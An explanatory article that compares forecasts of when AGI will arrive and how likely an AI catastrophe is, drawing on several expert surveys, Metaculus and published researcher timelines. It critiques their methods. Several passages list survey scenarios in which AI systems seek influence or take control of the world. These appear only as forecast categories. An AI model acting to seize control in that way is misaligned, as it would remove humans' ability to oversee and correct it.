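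In its first survey in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-level scale by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

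### Converting 2050 into an unconditional date

The institute's announcement summarizes the result as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". That median applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts consider 80% likely. The experts therefore put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 below 50%, although the announcement's wording suggests even odds.

Let *p* be the chance of agreement before 2100, and let *F(t)* be the chance that it comes by year *t*, given that it comes before 2100. The overall chance of agreement by year *t* is then

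$$P(t) = p \times F(t)$$

For even odds overall, 0.80 × *F(t)* must equal 0.50, so *F(t)* must be 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. The date to look for is therefore the 62.5th percentile of the conditional curve. It lies halfway between the 50th percentile (2050) and the 75th (2065), and if the curve is a straight line between those points, the year is

$$2050 + \frac{62.5 - 50}{75 - 50} \times (2065 - 2050) = 2057.5$$

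or about 2057.

| By the end of | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 | about 62.5% | about 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The superforecasters' even-odds date must also be later than 2047, by an amount that depends on how fast their curve rises after that year.

Assuming a straight line introduces a small error. If the probability of AGI arriving in a given year falls over time, as it usually does in AGI forecasts, the curve rises faster just after 2050 than just before 2065, and the true date is a little earlier than 2057.

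A bigger problem is that 80%, 2050 and 2065 are each the median of a separate set of answers, so it may be that no single expert holds all three views. Here are three invented experts.

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Expert B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expert C | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Group median | 80% | 50% | 47.5% |

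Multiplying the group medians gives 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%, but the median of the experts' overall forecasts is 47.5%. With other numbers, the product could be too high instead. The error disappears if the experts who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same expert then gives the median answer to each question and the median overall forecast. That seems plausible for real experts, so 2057 is probably not far off. The exact method is to convert each expert's answers before taking the median.

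### Letting the panel decide

Strictly speaking, panelists in Wave 8 forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Nobody can directly measure whether AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job, so the institute uses a vote of informed people to get a definite answer for scoring the forecasts.

The drawback is that panelists have to predict their colleagues' judgments as well as AI progress. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050. Someone who expects the panel to mistake an impressive system for AGI should give a date before they expect AGI to arrive. Nobody knows who will be on such a panel in 2050 or how strictly they will read the definition.

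This way of settling questions caused a dispute in November 2025 over a result from the first survey. The institute had described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The moderate one falls in between. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that experts on average gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one.

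The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and had never asked for those probabilities. The critic compared this to an election, where a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote could have a 70% or 90% chance of winning rather than a 55% chance.

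Whether a predicted share can stand in for a probability depends on how people expect the panel to vote. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a probability *p* that 2030 really will look most like the rapid scenario. If it does, a share *s*₁ of the panel will say so, and if it does not, a share *s*₀ will say so anyway. Under a squared-error scoring rule, the panelist does best by reporting the average share they expect:

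$$\text{expected share} = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0$$

Panelists with very different beliefs can all arrive at 23%.

| Chance the rapid scenario fits best | Share choosing "rapid" if it does | Share choosing "rapid" if it does not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The institute's original wording is right only for someone like the panelist in the middle row, who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. That is unlikely when the three scenarios are so loosely defined. A co-author of the report replied that judging forecasts by the panel's later opinion lets the institute reward accuracy and draws on the wisdom of crowds, and at first defended presenting the figures as probabilities. By 2 December the institute had changed the text, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid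 scenario.

The correction makes the sentence accurate, but it doesn't show what respondents had in mind. Some of them probably skimmed several pages of scenario description and wrote down how likely they thought rapid progress was. The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids this problem because panelists gave the probability that *more than half* of the panel will agree, which either happens or doesn't. Their 80% is therefore a real probability, though it is still about the outcome of a vote.

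The critic also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot. In it, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Since respondents had no slower option, the list might have led them to expect faster progress. The report's author replied that some panelists had complained of the opposite, because they thought the slow scenario had already happened. A unanimous vote is also unlikely because people who disagree about what AI could do in 2025 may well disagree about which scenario came true by 2030.

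### The 2022 Persuasion Tournament

Before LEAP, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win money for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

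Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the answers to two questions about AGI. One was about the first single AI system to pass four tests:

- It can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human.
- It is highly competent at answering questions across many fields of expertise.
- It is highly competent at programming problems of the kind companies set in job interviews.
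- It can learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from 100 hours of play or less.

The other question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by a given year that AGI exists. This leaves the definition of AGI to one person, much as LEAP leaves it to a panel.

| Group | Median year for the four tests | 90% range | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
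|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035–2120 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029–2097 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 | 2029–2100 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The samples were small. Only nine AI experts answered the question about the four tests, and only five answered the one about Bostrom.

A survey after the tournament defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or that transforms the economy as profoundly as such a substitute would. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, though the group's median date for the four tests was 2060. These answers are compatible because a system could pass an interview and an Atari game and still be unable to do a nurse's job. Two other results are harder to reconcile, since about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, but about 38% agreed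 that AGI will arise within the next 50 years, that is, by 2072.

Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed much more about how dangerous AI is than about when AGI will arrive. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI causing human extinction (which includes reducing the population below 5,000) and for AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
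|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |

Most of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts is about what happens once AGI exists. Superforecasters also expect AGI later, which leaves less of the century for it to do harm, but a large gap remained when both groups were told to assume AGI by 2070 in the survey after the tournament. Superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. (The starting figures are for people who answered both times, so they differ slightly from those in the table.)

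LEAP's more recent figures for the same kind of catastrophe span a similar range. In Wave 9 (May and June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. In the rapid case, the experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

The institute could not score forecasts about 2100 in time to reward the forecasters, so for its long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the other participants will say and earn more if they are right. Those who did this best gave lower risks. In the top fifth, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. If people who are better at predicting other forecasters' answers are also better at predicting events,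 these lower estimates deserve more weight. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together.

The institute had hoped that months of argument would bring the two sides closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. On the date for the four tests, the spread of superforecasters' medians shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Discussion seems to have brought the superforecasters closer together and may have driven the AI experts further apart, but there were only nine AI experts, so one or two of them could account for the wider spread.

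Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because they would not be held to account for forecasts about 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. Participants who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more mundane explanations. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, and that they had forgotten their own reasoning by then. Another thought written comments were a poor way to discuss anything so complicated. According to a reader of the report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left nobody to answer many of the arguments.

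The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate on questions that came due by mid-2025, so short-term results have not shown who is right. It also ran a structured debate in 2023 to find out why worried and sceptical forecasters disagree.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and revise them at any time. It combines these forecasts into a running community estimate, so its AGI dates move from week to week, whereas a survey records opinions at one point in time. Its two main questions about AGI each have more than 1,800 forecasters.

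The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), sets tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. A single system must pass a Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for fooling judges in typed conversation. It must also resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the math section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

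*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets a stricter standard. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert-level questions in many subjects, solve interview-level programming problems and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Manifold's copy of the question, a prediction market with the same title, specifies that judges in the Turing test may send images and audio as well as text. The tournament's four tests overlap with these requirements but do not include a robotics task.

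Both questions require one system to pass every test. A question could therefore stay open even after AI greatly exceeds most people at mathematics and programming, because the system cannot build the model car or because nobody has run the right kind of Turing test.

| When Metaculus gave the estimate | Median, weakly general AI | Median, general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
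| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Late 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The evidence for 2020 is thinner. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, gives Metaculus's median that year as about 50 years away, or around 2070, without making clear which question the figure comes from. If it is roughly right for general AI, the median moved about 30 years earlier between 2020 and late 2022, and about another ten years earlier by early 2025.

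Since then, the median has shown little net change. It moved three years later during 2025 and then back again, and the Metaculus estimate in late 2026 is within two weeks of the one from early 2025. The date for weakly general AI has moved by only about a year since 2022. This stability could equally mean that forecasters had the date about right or that they keep putting off the difficult tests.

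Metaculus forecasts on related questions are not fully consistent. In mid-2026, forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. If weakly general AI arrives in September 2027, that puts superintelligence in early 2030, several months before their median for the first general AI system. Adding medians is only approximate, and fewer people had answered the superintelligence question, but it is odd to expect a vastly superhuman mind before a machine that can pass for a human and build a model car. On another question, forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI.

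In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036, while LEAP's experts had just given AGI, as LEAP defines it, only about a 20% chance by 2039. Different definitions must explain part of this gap, since passing a fixed set of tests is much easier than beating most professionals in every desk job. But the 2022 figures suggest that it also matters who answers. In October of that year, the tournament's superforecasters put the passing of their four tests at 2060, while Metaculus forecasters put general AI, which Hadshar considers the harder target, at 2040. Definitions cannot explain that gap, because the superforecasters gave the later date to the easier milestone.

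## Surveys of people who work on AI safety

People who work on AI safety expect AGI sooner than most machine-learning researchers do, and they give much higher probabilities of disaster. They have usually thought about the subject for longer than conference authors who are paid $50 to fill in a questionnaire. But many of them chose the work because they already believed the danger was large, so surveys of the field partly reflect who chooses to join it.

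The main recent figures come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in existential risk work. The organizers polled attendees in February 2026, before the event, and published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. They acknowledge that this adds a second selection effect to that of the guest list.

### Even odds of AGI by 2033

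The organizers defined AGI as one or more AI systems able to do all the work in more than 90% of the job roles that existed in 2025. A role counted once machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer used them. Respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, and could also give a year for a 25% chance.

| | 50% chance of AGI (59 answers) | 25% chance of AGI (48 answers) |
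|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2033 | 2030 |
| Mean year | 2034 | 2030 |
| Middle half of answers | 2031–2036 | 2028–2031 |
| Earliest and latest | 2027–2045 | 2026–2040 |

Of the summit's respondents, 22% gave AGI at least even odds of arriving by 2030, and 73% gave it at least even odds by 2035. In 2024, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years, but wrongly believed that their colleagues did. Most of the summit's respondents still put even odds more than five years away.

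The summit's definition closely follows the one Grace and colleagues used for full automation of labor, which their 2023 survey dated to 2116. It differs mainly in requiring 90% of roles rather than every occupation. One reader of the results thought this change explained why the summit's dates are so close together, while another thought the choice of respondents mattered more.

The second explanation is more convincing. Two months after the summit survey, LEAP's experts gave a conditional median of 2050, even though their definition of AGI left out physical work. Their definition is stricter in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain the whole seventeen-year gap.

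A reader contrasted the survey's narrow range, 2031 to 2036, with the ranges of more than a century that some well-known forecasters give for superintelligence. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied that the survey's range shows how much people's median dates differed, not how uncertain each person was. The 25% dates give a little information about individual uncertainty. If a typical respondent's probability rises from 25% to 50% in three years and their timeline is right-skewed, it would not reach 75% until after 2036. In the same discussion, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%.

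### What the 25% risk covers

The risk question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%. Half the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers from 20% to 29% were the most common, with a second cluster at 50% and above. Nine people gave 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is so much higher than the median.

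The question does not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that ended humanity would also count. One respondent put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilization. The 25% is therefore an estimate of total risk, and each person's estimate for AI alone must be the same or lower. Since most of these people work on AI, the difference is probably small for most of them, but the survey didn't measure it.

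Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. One did not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still have a major influence, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another excluded a future in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that shares many of their values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their lives today.

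People with the same beliefs can give very different answers depending on which of these readings they use. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to extinction, 10% to AI systems taking control and discarding human values, and 20% to AI systems taking control but preserving those values. They would answer 15% if they took disempowerment to require the loss of human values, and 35% if they thought losing control was enough. Someone who saw only the two numbers would think they reflected a serious disagreement about AI.

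The AGI definition caused a similar but smaller problem. One respondent pointed out that more than 10% of roles need hands or a body, such as construction, hairdressing or waiting tables, so AI could not reach the 90% threshold with desk jobs alone. Another expected robots to be the last obstacle and would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work only. A third noted that many arguments for slow progress are about how long businesses take to adopt AI, which the definition excludes.

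### Earlier dates and higher risks

Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between a person's predicted AGI year and their risk estimate was r = −0.25, where −1 is a perfect negative linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

The relationship is weak. Differences in AGI dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in risk estimates (r² ≈ 0.06). The risk estimates have a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so someone whose date is one standard deviation earlier than average would be expected to give a risk about 6 points higher (0.25 × 24). If the 59 respondents were a random sample of a larger group, the 95% confidence interval for r would be about −0.48 to +0.01, which just includes zero.

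Even if the correlation is real, it could have several causes. The most obvious is probably that a shorter wait leaves less time to make AI safe. People who expect AI to become powerful quickly may also expect it to be harder to control, without one belief causing the other. Or respondents may have picked up both views from the same colleagues. The 2100 deadline could also contribute, because AGI that arrives later has less time to cause a disaster before then, but even the latest date anyone gave, 2045, leaves 55 years.

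The correlation compares different people at one time, so it can't show that someone who comes to expect AGI sooner will raise their risk estimate. Among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, expected dates moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but risk estimates did not rise.

Selection may also have weakened the correlation. People who expect AGI late and think it will probably be safe have little reason to work on existential risk, so few of them would have been at the summit. Including them would strengthen the tendency for people who expect AGI later to give lower estimates of risk.

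Dates seem more closely tied to priorities. Respondents whose median estimate was 2032 or earlier leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended), while those with later medians leaned clearly towards fewer.

### Who was invited and what they had read

The organizers described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, which drew several objections when they published the results. One critic called the process an echo chamber, where organizers invite people who broadly agree, give them memos by some of the group's most central members, poll them, and then report that the field's leaders agree. The critic guessed that the group's outlook represents about 30% of thinking on the subject.

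An organizer accepted that the guests shared an outlook and considered this fair for an event about existential risk. Another reader thought this missed the point, because several schools of thought care about existential risk and disagree with each other. The reader listed five that the critic's description left out:

- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers tend to think that superintelligence would very probably be disastrous
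- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact
- people around Anthropic, who are more favorable to racing ahead

An attendee said that about two and a half of the five schools were decently represented. The reader cared less about numbers than about whether the organizers had invited each school's strongest critics of the consensus, and suspected that averaging over such a large meeting mixed the views of a few original thinkers with those of many people who are not leaders in that sense.

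It isn't clear whether surveying a broader group would raise or lower the median. More people from MIRI would raise it and more academics would probably lower it, so the clearest effect might be a wider spread. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with a background in machine learning whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But safety researchers were only 9% of the sample, and most of them came from one fellowship program.

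Selection affects estimates of dates as well as risks. One commenter noted that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to choose a career in AI safety, and that people who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. The 2033 median may therefore be early for the same reason that the 25% risk estimate is high.

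A defender of the summit's figures could reply that safety researchers worry more because they know more. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the concept were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The cause could just as easily run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

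A poll of a Harvard audience provides some evidence against a simple link between knowledge and worry. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people before and after a March 2026 talk by co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both polls gave a median estimate in the 40–60% range for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI. How much they already knew about the arguments made no significant difference to their answers. The question had no deadline and told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the summit's. Still, members of the public who chose to attend a talk about human extinction gave higher estimates than professionals did, which suggests that people interested in the subject can give high estimates without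 being experts.

The critic's complaint about the memos mostly concerned a different part of the survey. Several widely read memos argued for more attention to the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 respondents said this risk deserved more resources. The organizer replied that the team had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and that many people had probably answered before reading any, though the organizer did not have full data on this. The organizer agreed that the memos had influenced the answers but thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied.

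Two experiments support the organizer, at least for people who already know the arguments. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the danger of AGI and, as a baseline, a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading, and the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares found that 60% of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates after hearing a talk. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten is a very small sample, and hearing a stranger's talk is different from reading memos by respected colleagues. But most of the summit's guests had already had years to form their views on AGI and extinction, so a few memos probably changed the 2033 and 25% figures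 little, and the choice of guests is a more serious problem.

### The size of the risk in 2021

In May 2021, after an online argument about whether an analysis had put AI risk too low, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a two-question survey to about 117 people. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy or two university research centers, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four of them replied.

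Respondents answered two questions about how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first, the cause was too little technical AI safety research by humanity, and in the second, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

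Some respondents gave the two causes very different probabilities. One gave 20% to the first and 90% to the second because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Others pointed out that developers might ignore a technical solution even if researchers found one.

Answers to the second question ranged from 2% to 98% and varied a lot by employer. The median was 70% among the five respondents who named MIRI and 26% among the six who named OpenAI. With groups this small, a few extra replies from one organization can noticeably change the overall result.

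"Drastically less" was also open to interpretation. Bensinger would have counted the loss of 10% of the future's potential value, while others thought most of it would have to be lost. One respondent was unsure whether the phrase covered a wonderful future that could have been better still, and gave 20% as a compromise between that reading and the destruction of the world. Another answered 50% but said their answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading.

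Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give the first cause more than a 10% chance. Of the 19 relevant respondents, 11 (58%) did. Bensinger took this as evidence against the prediction, first made in 2017, but thought the field might also have changed since then. As with the dates in AE Studio's survey, someone in the field had overestimated how extreme their colleagues' views were.

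### Which catastrophe, if there is one

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published another survey of the same community in 2021. They had sent it in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Its main question told respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
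- Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, and humanity dies out or loses all control.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans.
- People deliberately misuse AI.
- Something else happens.

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". (Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%.) Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians, and each named scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

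The first three scenarios all involve AI systems taking control or gradually displacing human influence, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50%. The published results contain no estimate of the total risk, so this figure is not the probability of losing control to AI. In an online argument about how much risk researchers see, one participant linked to this survey by mistake, and another pointed out that it lacked a total.

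The usual conditional estimate starts with AGI and asks how likely a catastrophe is. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett reversed the direction by starting with the catastrophe and asking how it came about. If C is an existential catastrophe caused by AI and S is one of the ways it could happen, they asked for

$$P(S \mid C) = \frac{P(S \text{ and } C)}{P(C)}$$

A respondent's estimate of the share of total risk that comes from one kind of AI catastrophe doesn't show how large they think the total risk is. If they decided that every kind was ten times less likely than they had thought, the risk from that kind and the total risk would both fall by a factor of ten, so their answer would stay the same. Similarly, someone can know that pilot error causes half of all plane crashes without knowing how often planes crash.

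Two invented respondents could therefore agree completely on the scenario question while holding opposite views about the danger.

| | Chance of an AI catastrophe | Share of catastrophes in which AI takes control | Chance of a catastrophe in which AI takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Respondent B | 80% | 50% | 40% |

A reader needs the second column to get from the third to the last, and it has to come from a separate question. The survey asked one, but the first published summary left out the results. A member of the team later reported that respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23% to an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and a median of 5% to one within the next 50 years.

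The team also asked respondents to estimate the risk if people aligned with effective altruism and related movements did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median estimate rose from 10% to 25% and the mean from 23% to 32%. Respondents evidently thought their own community's work would remove a good part of the risk, so their main estimates already assume that this work continues.

| Survey | Replies | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Median | Mean |
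|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe | AI, including misuse | None | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger's second question, May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically less valuable | AI not doing what its deployers intended | None | 30% | 40% |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

These figures don't show a trend, because the surveys asked about different outcomes, causes and deadlines. The difference between the first two is still odd. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted war and misuse as well as AI systems going wrong, so their question should have produced a higher median than Bensinger's, but the median was a third as high.

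Who answered probably explains part of the difference. MIRI staff were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other. However, the median on Bensinger's second question is still 26% after excluding MIRI staff and everyone who gave no employer. Bensinger's name on the survey may have encouraged high answers, since many recipients knew that Bensinger considered the risk high. The answer format in the earlier survey may have encouraged low answers. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%.

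## Alignment researchers who publish and revise their medians

Surveys usually don't record why people give the dates they do. A few researchers repeatedly publish their own forecasts and explain the changes, so readers can see what led them to revise a date and by how much. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has kept an unusually detailed record of its forecasts. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. It has two endings, one in which the race to build such AI continues and one in which the race slows down. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like, and that the group wanted to fill that gap.

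### Four milestones

The group gives separate dates for four milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC): the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
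- Superintelligence: an AI is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

The group's AGI dates refer to TED-AI. Both TED-AI and LEAP's definition exclude physical work, but TED-AI compares AI with top experts, while LEAP's definition uses the 90th-percentile professional.

The milestones for coding and research depend on whether a company would give up its human workers or its AI if it had to lose one. A company could reach Automated Coder and still employ many engineers, because people and AI together may do better than AI alone. These milestones come first because the group expects AI that can do AI research to speed up everything after it, a phase it calls takeoff.

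### From 2070 to 2027, and back to 2030

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published the AGI medians of Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as far back as it could find them. The last row applies an April 2026 update, which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
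| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, first half for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

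The earliest entries are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 on Metaculus, and the group guesses that this "maybe means something like" a median of 2070. The 2030 entry from November 2020 is about a different event, the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out. That could happen before AGI, so some of the twenty-year drop during 2020 may come from the change of question. The group doesn't explain the drop, but OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 that year may have contributed.

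Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI and stayed there for about two years. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how far AI would still be from doing real work once it had mastered the benchmarks. He said he probably found it convincing because the slowing gains from pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, had already shaped his intuitions.

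The move to the end of 2029 followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought AI might be able to do eight-hour software tasks half the time by August 2025, but it couldn't. Progress had still sped up, with the length of task AI could complete doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. These forecasters lengthened their timelines because they had allowed for even faster progress.

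Lifland, by contrast, started with long timelines. In 2021 he discounted short ones because he thought people who go into AI safety are biased towards them or selected for them, a worry critics also raised about the 2026 summit. He then "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, of competition mathematics and exam questions, and moved his median from 2060 to 2050. He attributes the move to 2038 to faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps to a shortened forecast by Ajeya Cotra, another researcher. He admits he has forgotten exactly why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines, which isn't evidence about AI.

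Lifland then moved his median to 2032 because of an early version of the group's model and higher scores than he expected on a test of AI research skills. He moved it back to 2033 because of corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and then to 2035 because of the first results from a new model.

The two medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in January 2026. The two researchers have worked together on the same models and cite each other's arguments as reasons for changing their minds, so they did not arrive at similar dates independently.

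### titotal's critique of the 2025 models

The two timeline models that accompanied *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of Automated Coder. In June 2025 a forum writer called titotal criticized the models at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

One of the main targets was the model that extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete. In a large share of its runs, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

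$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10\,T\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n})$$

This never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* is. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value.

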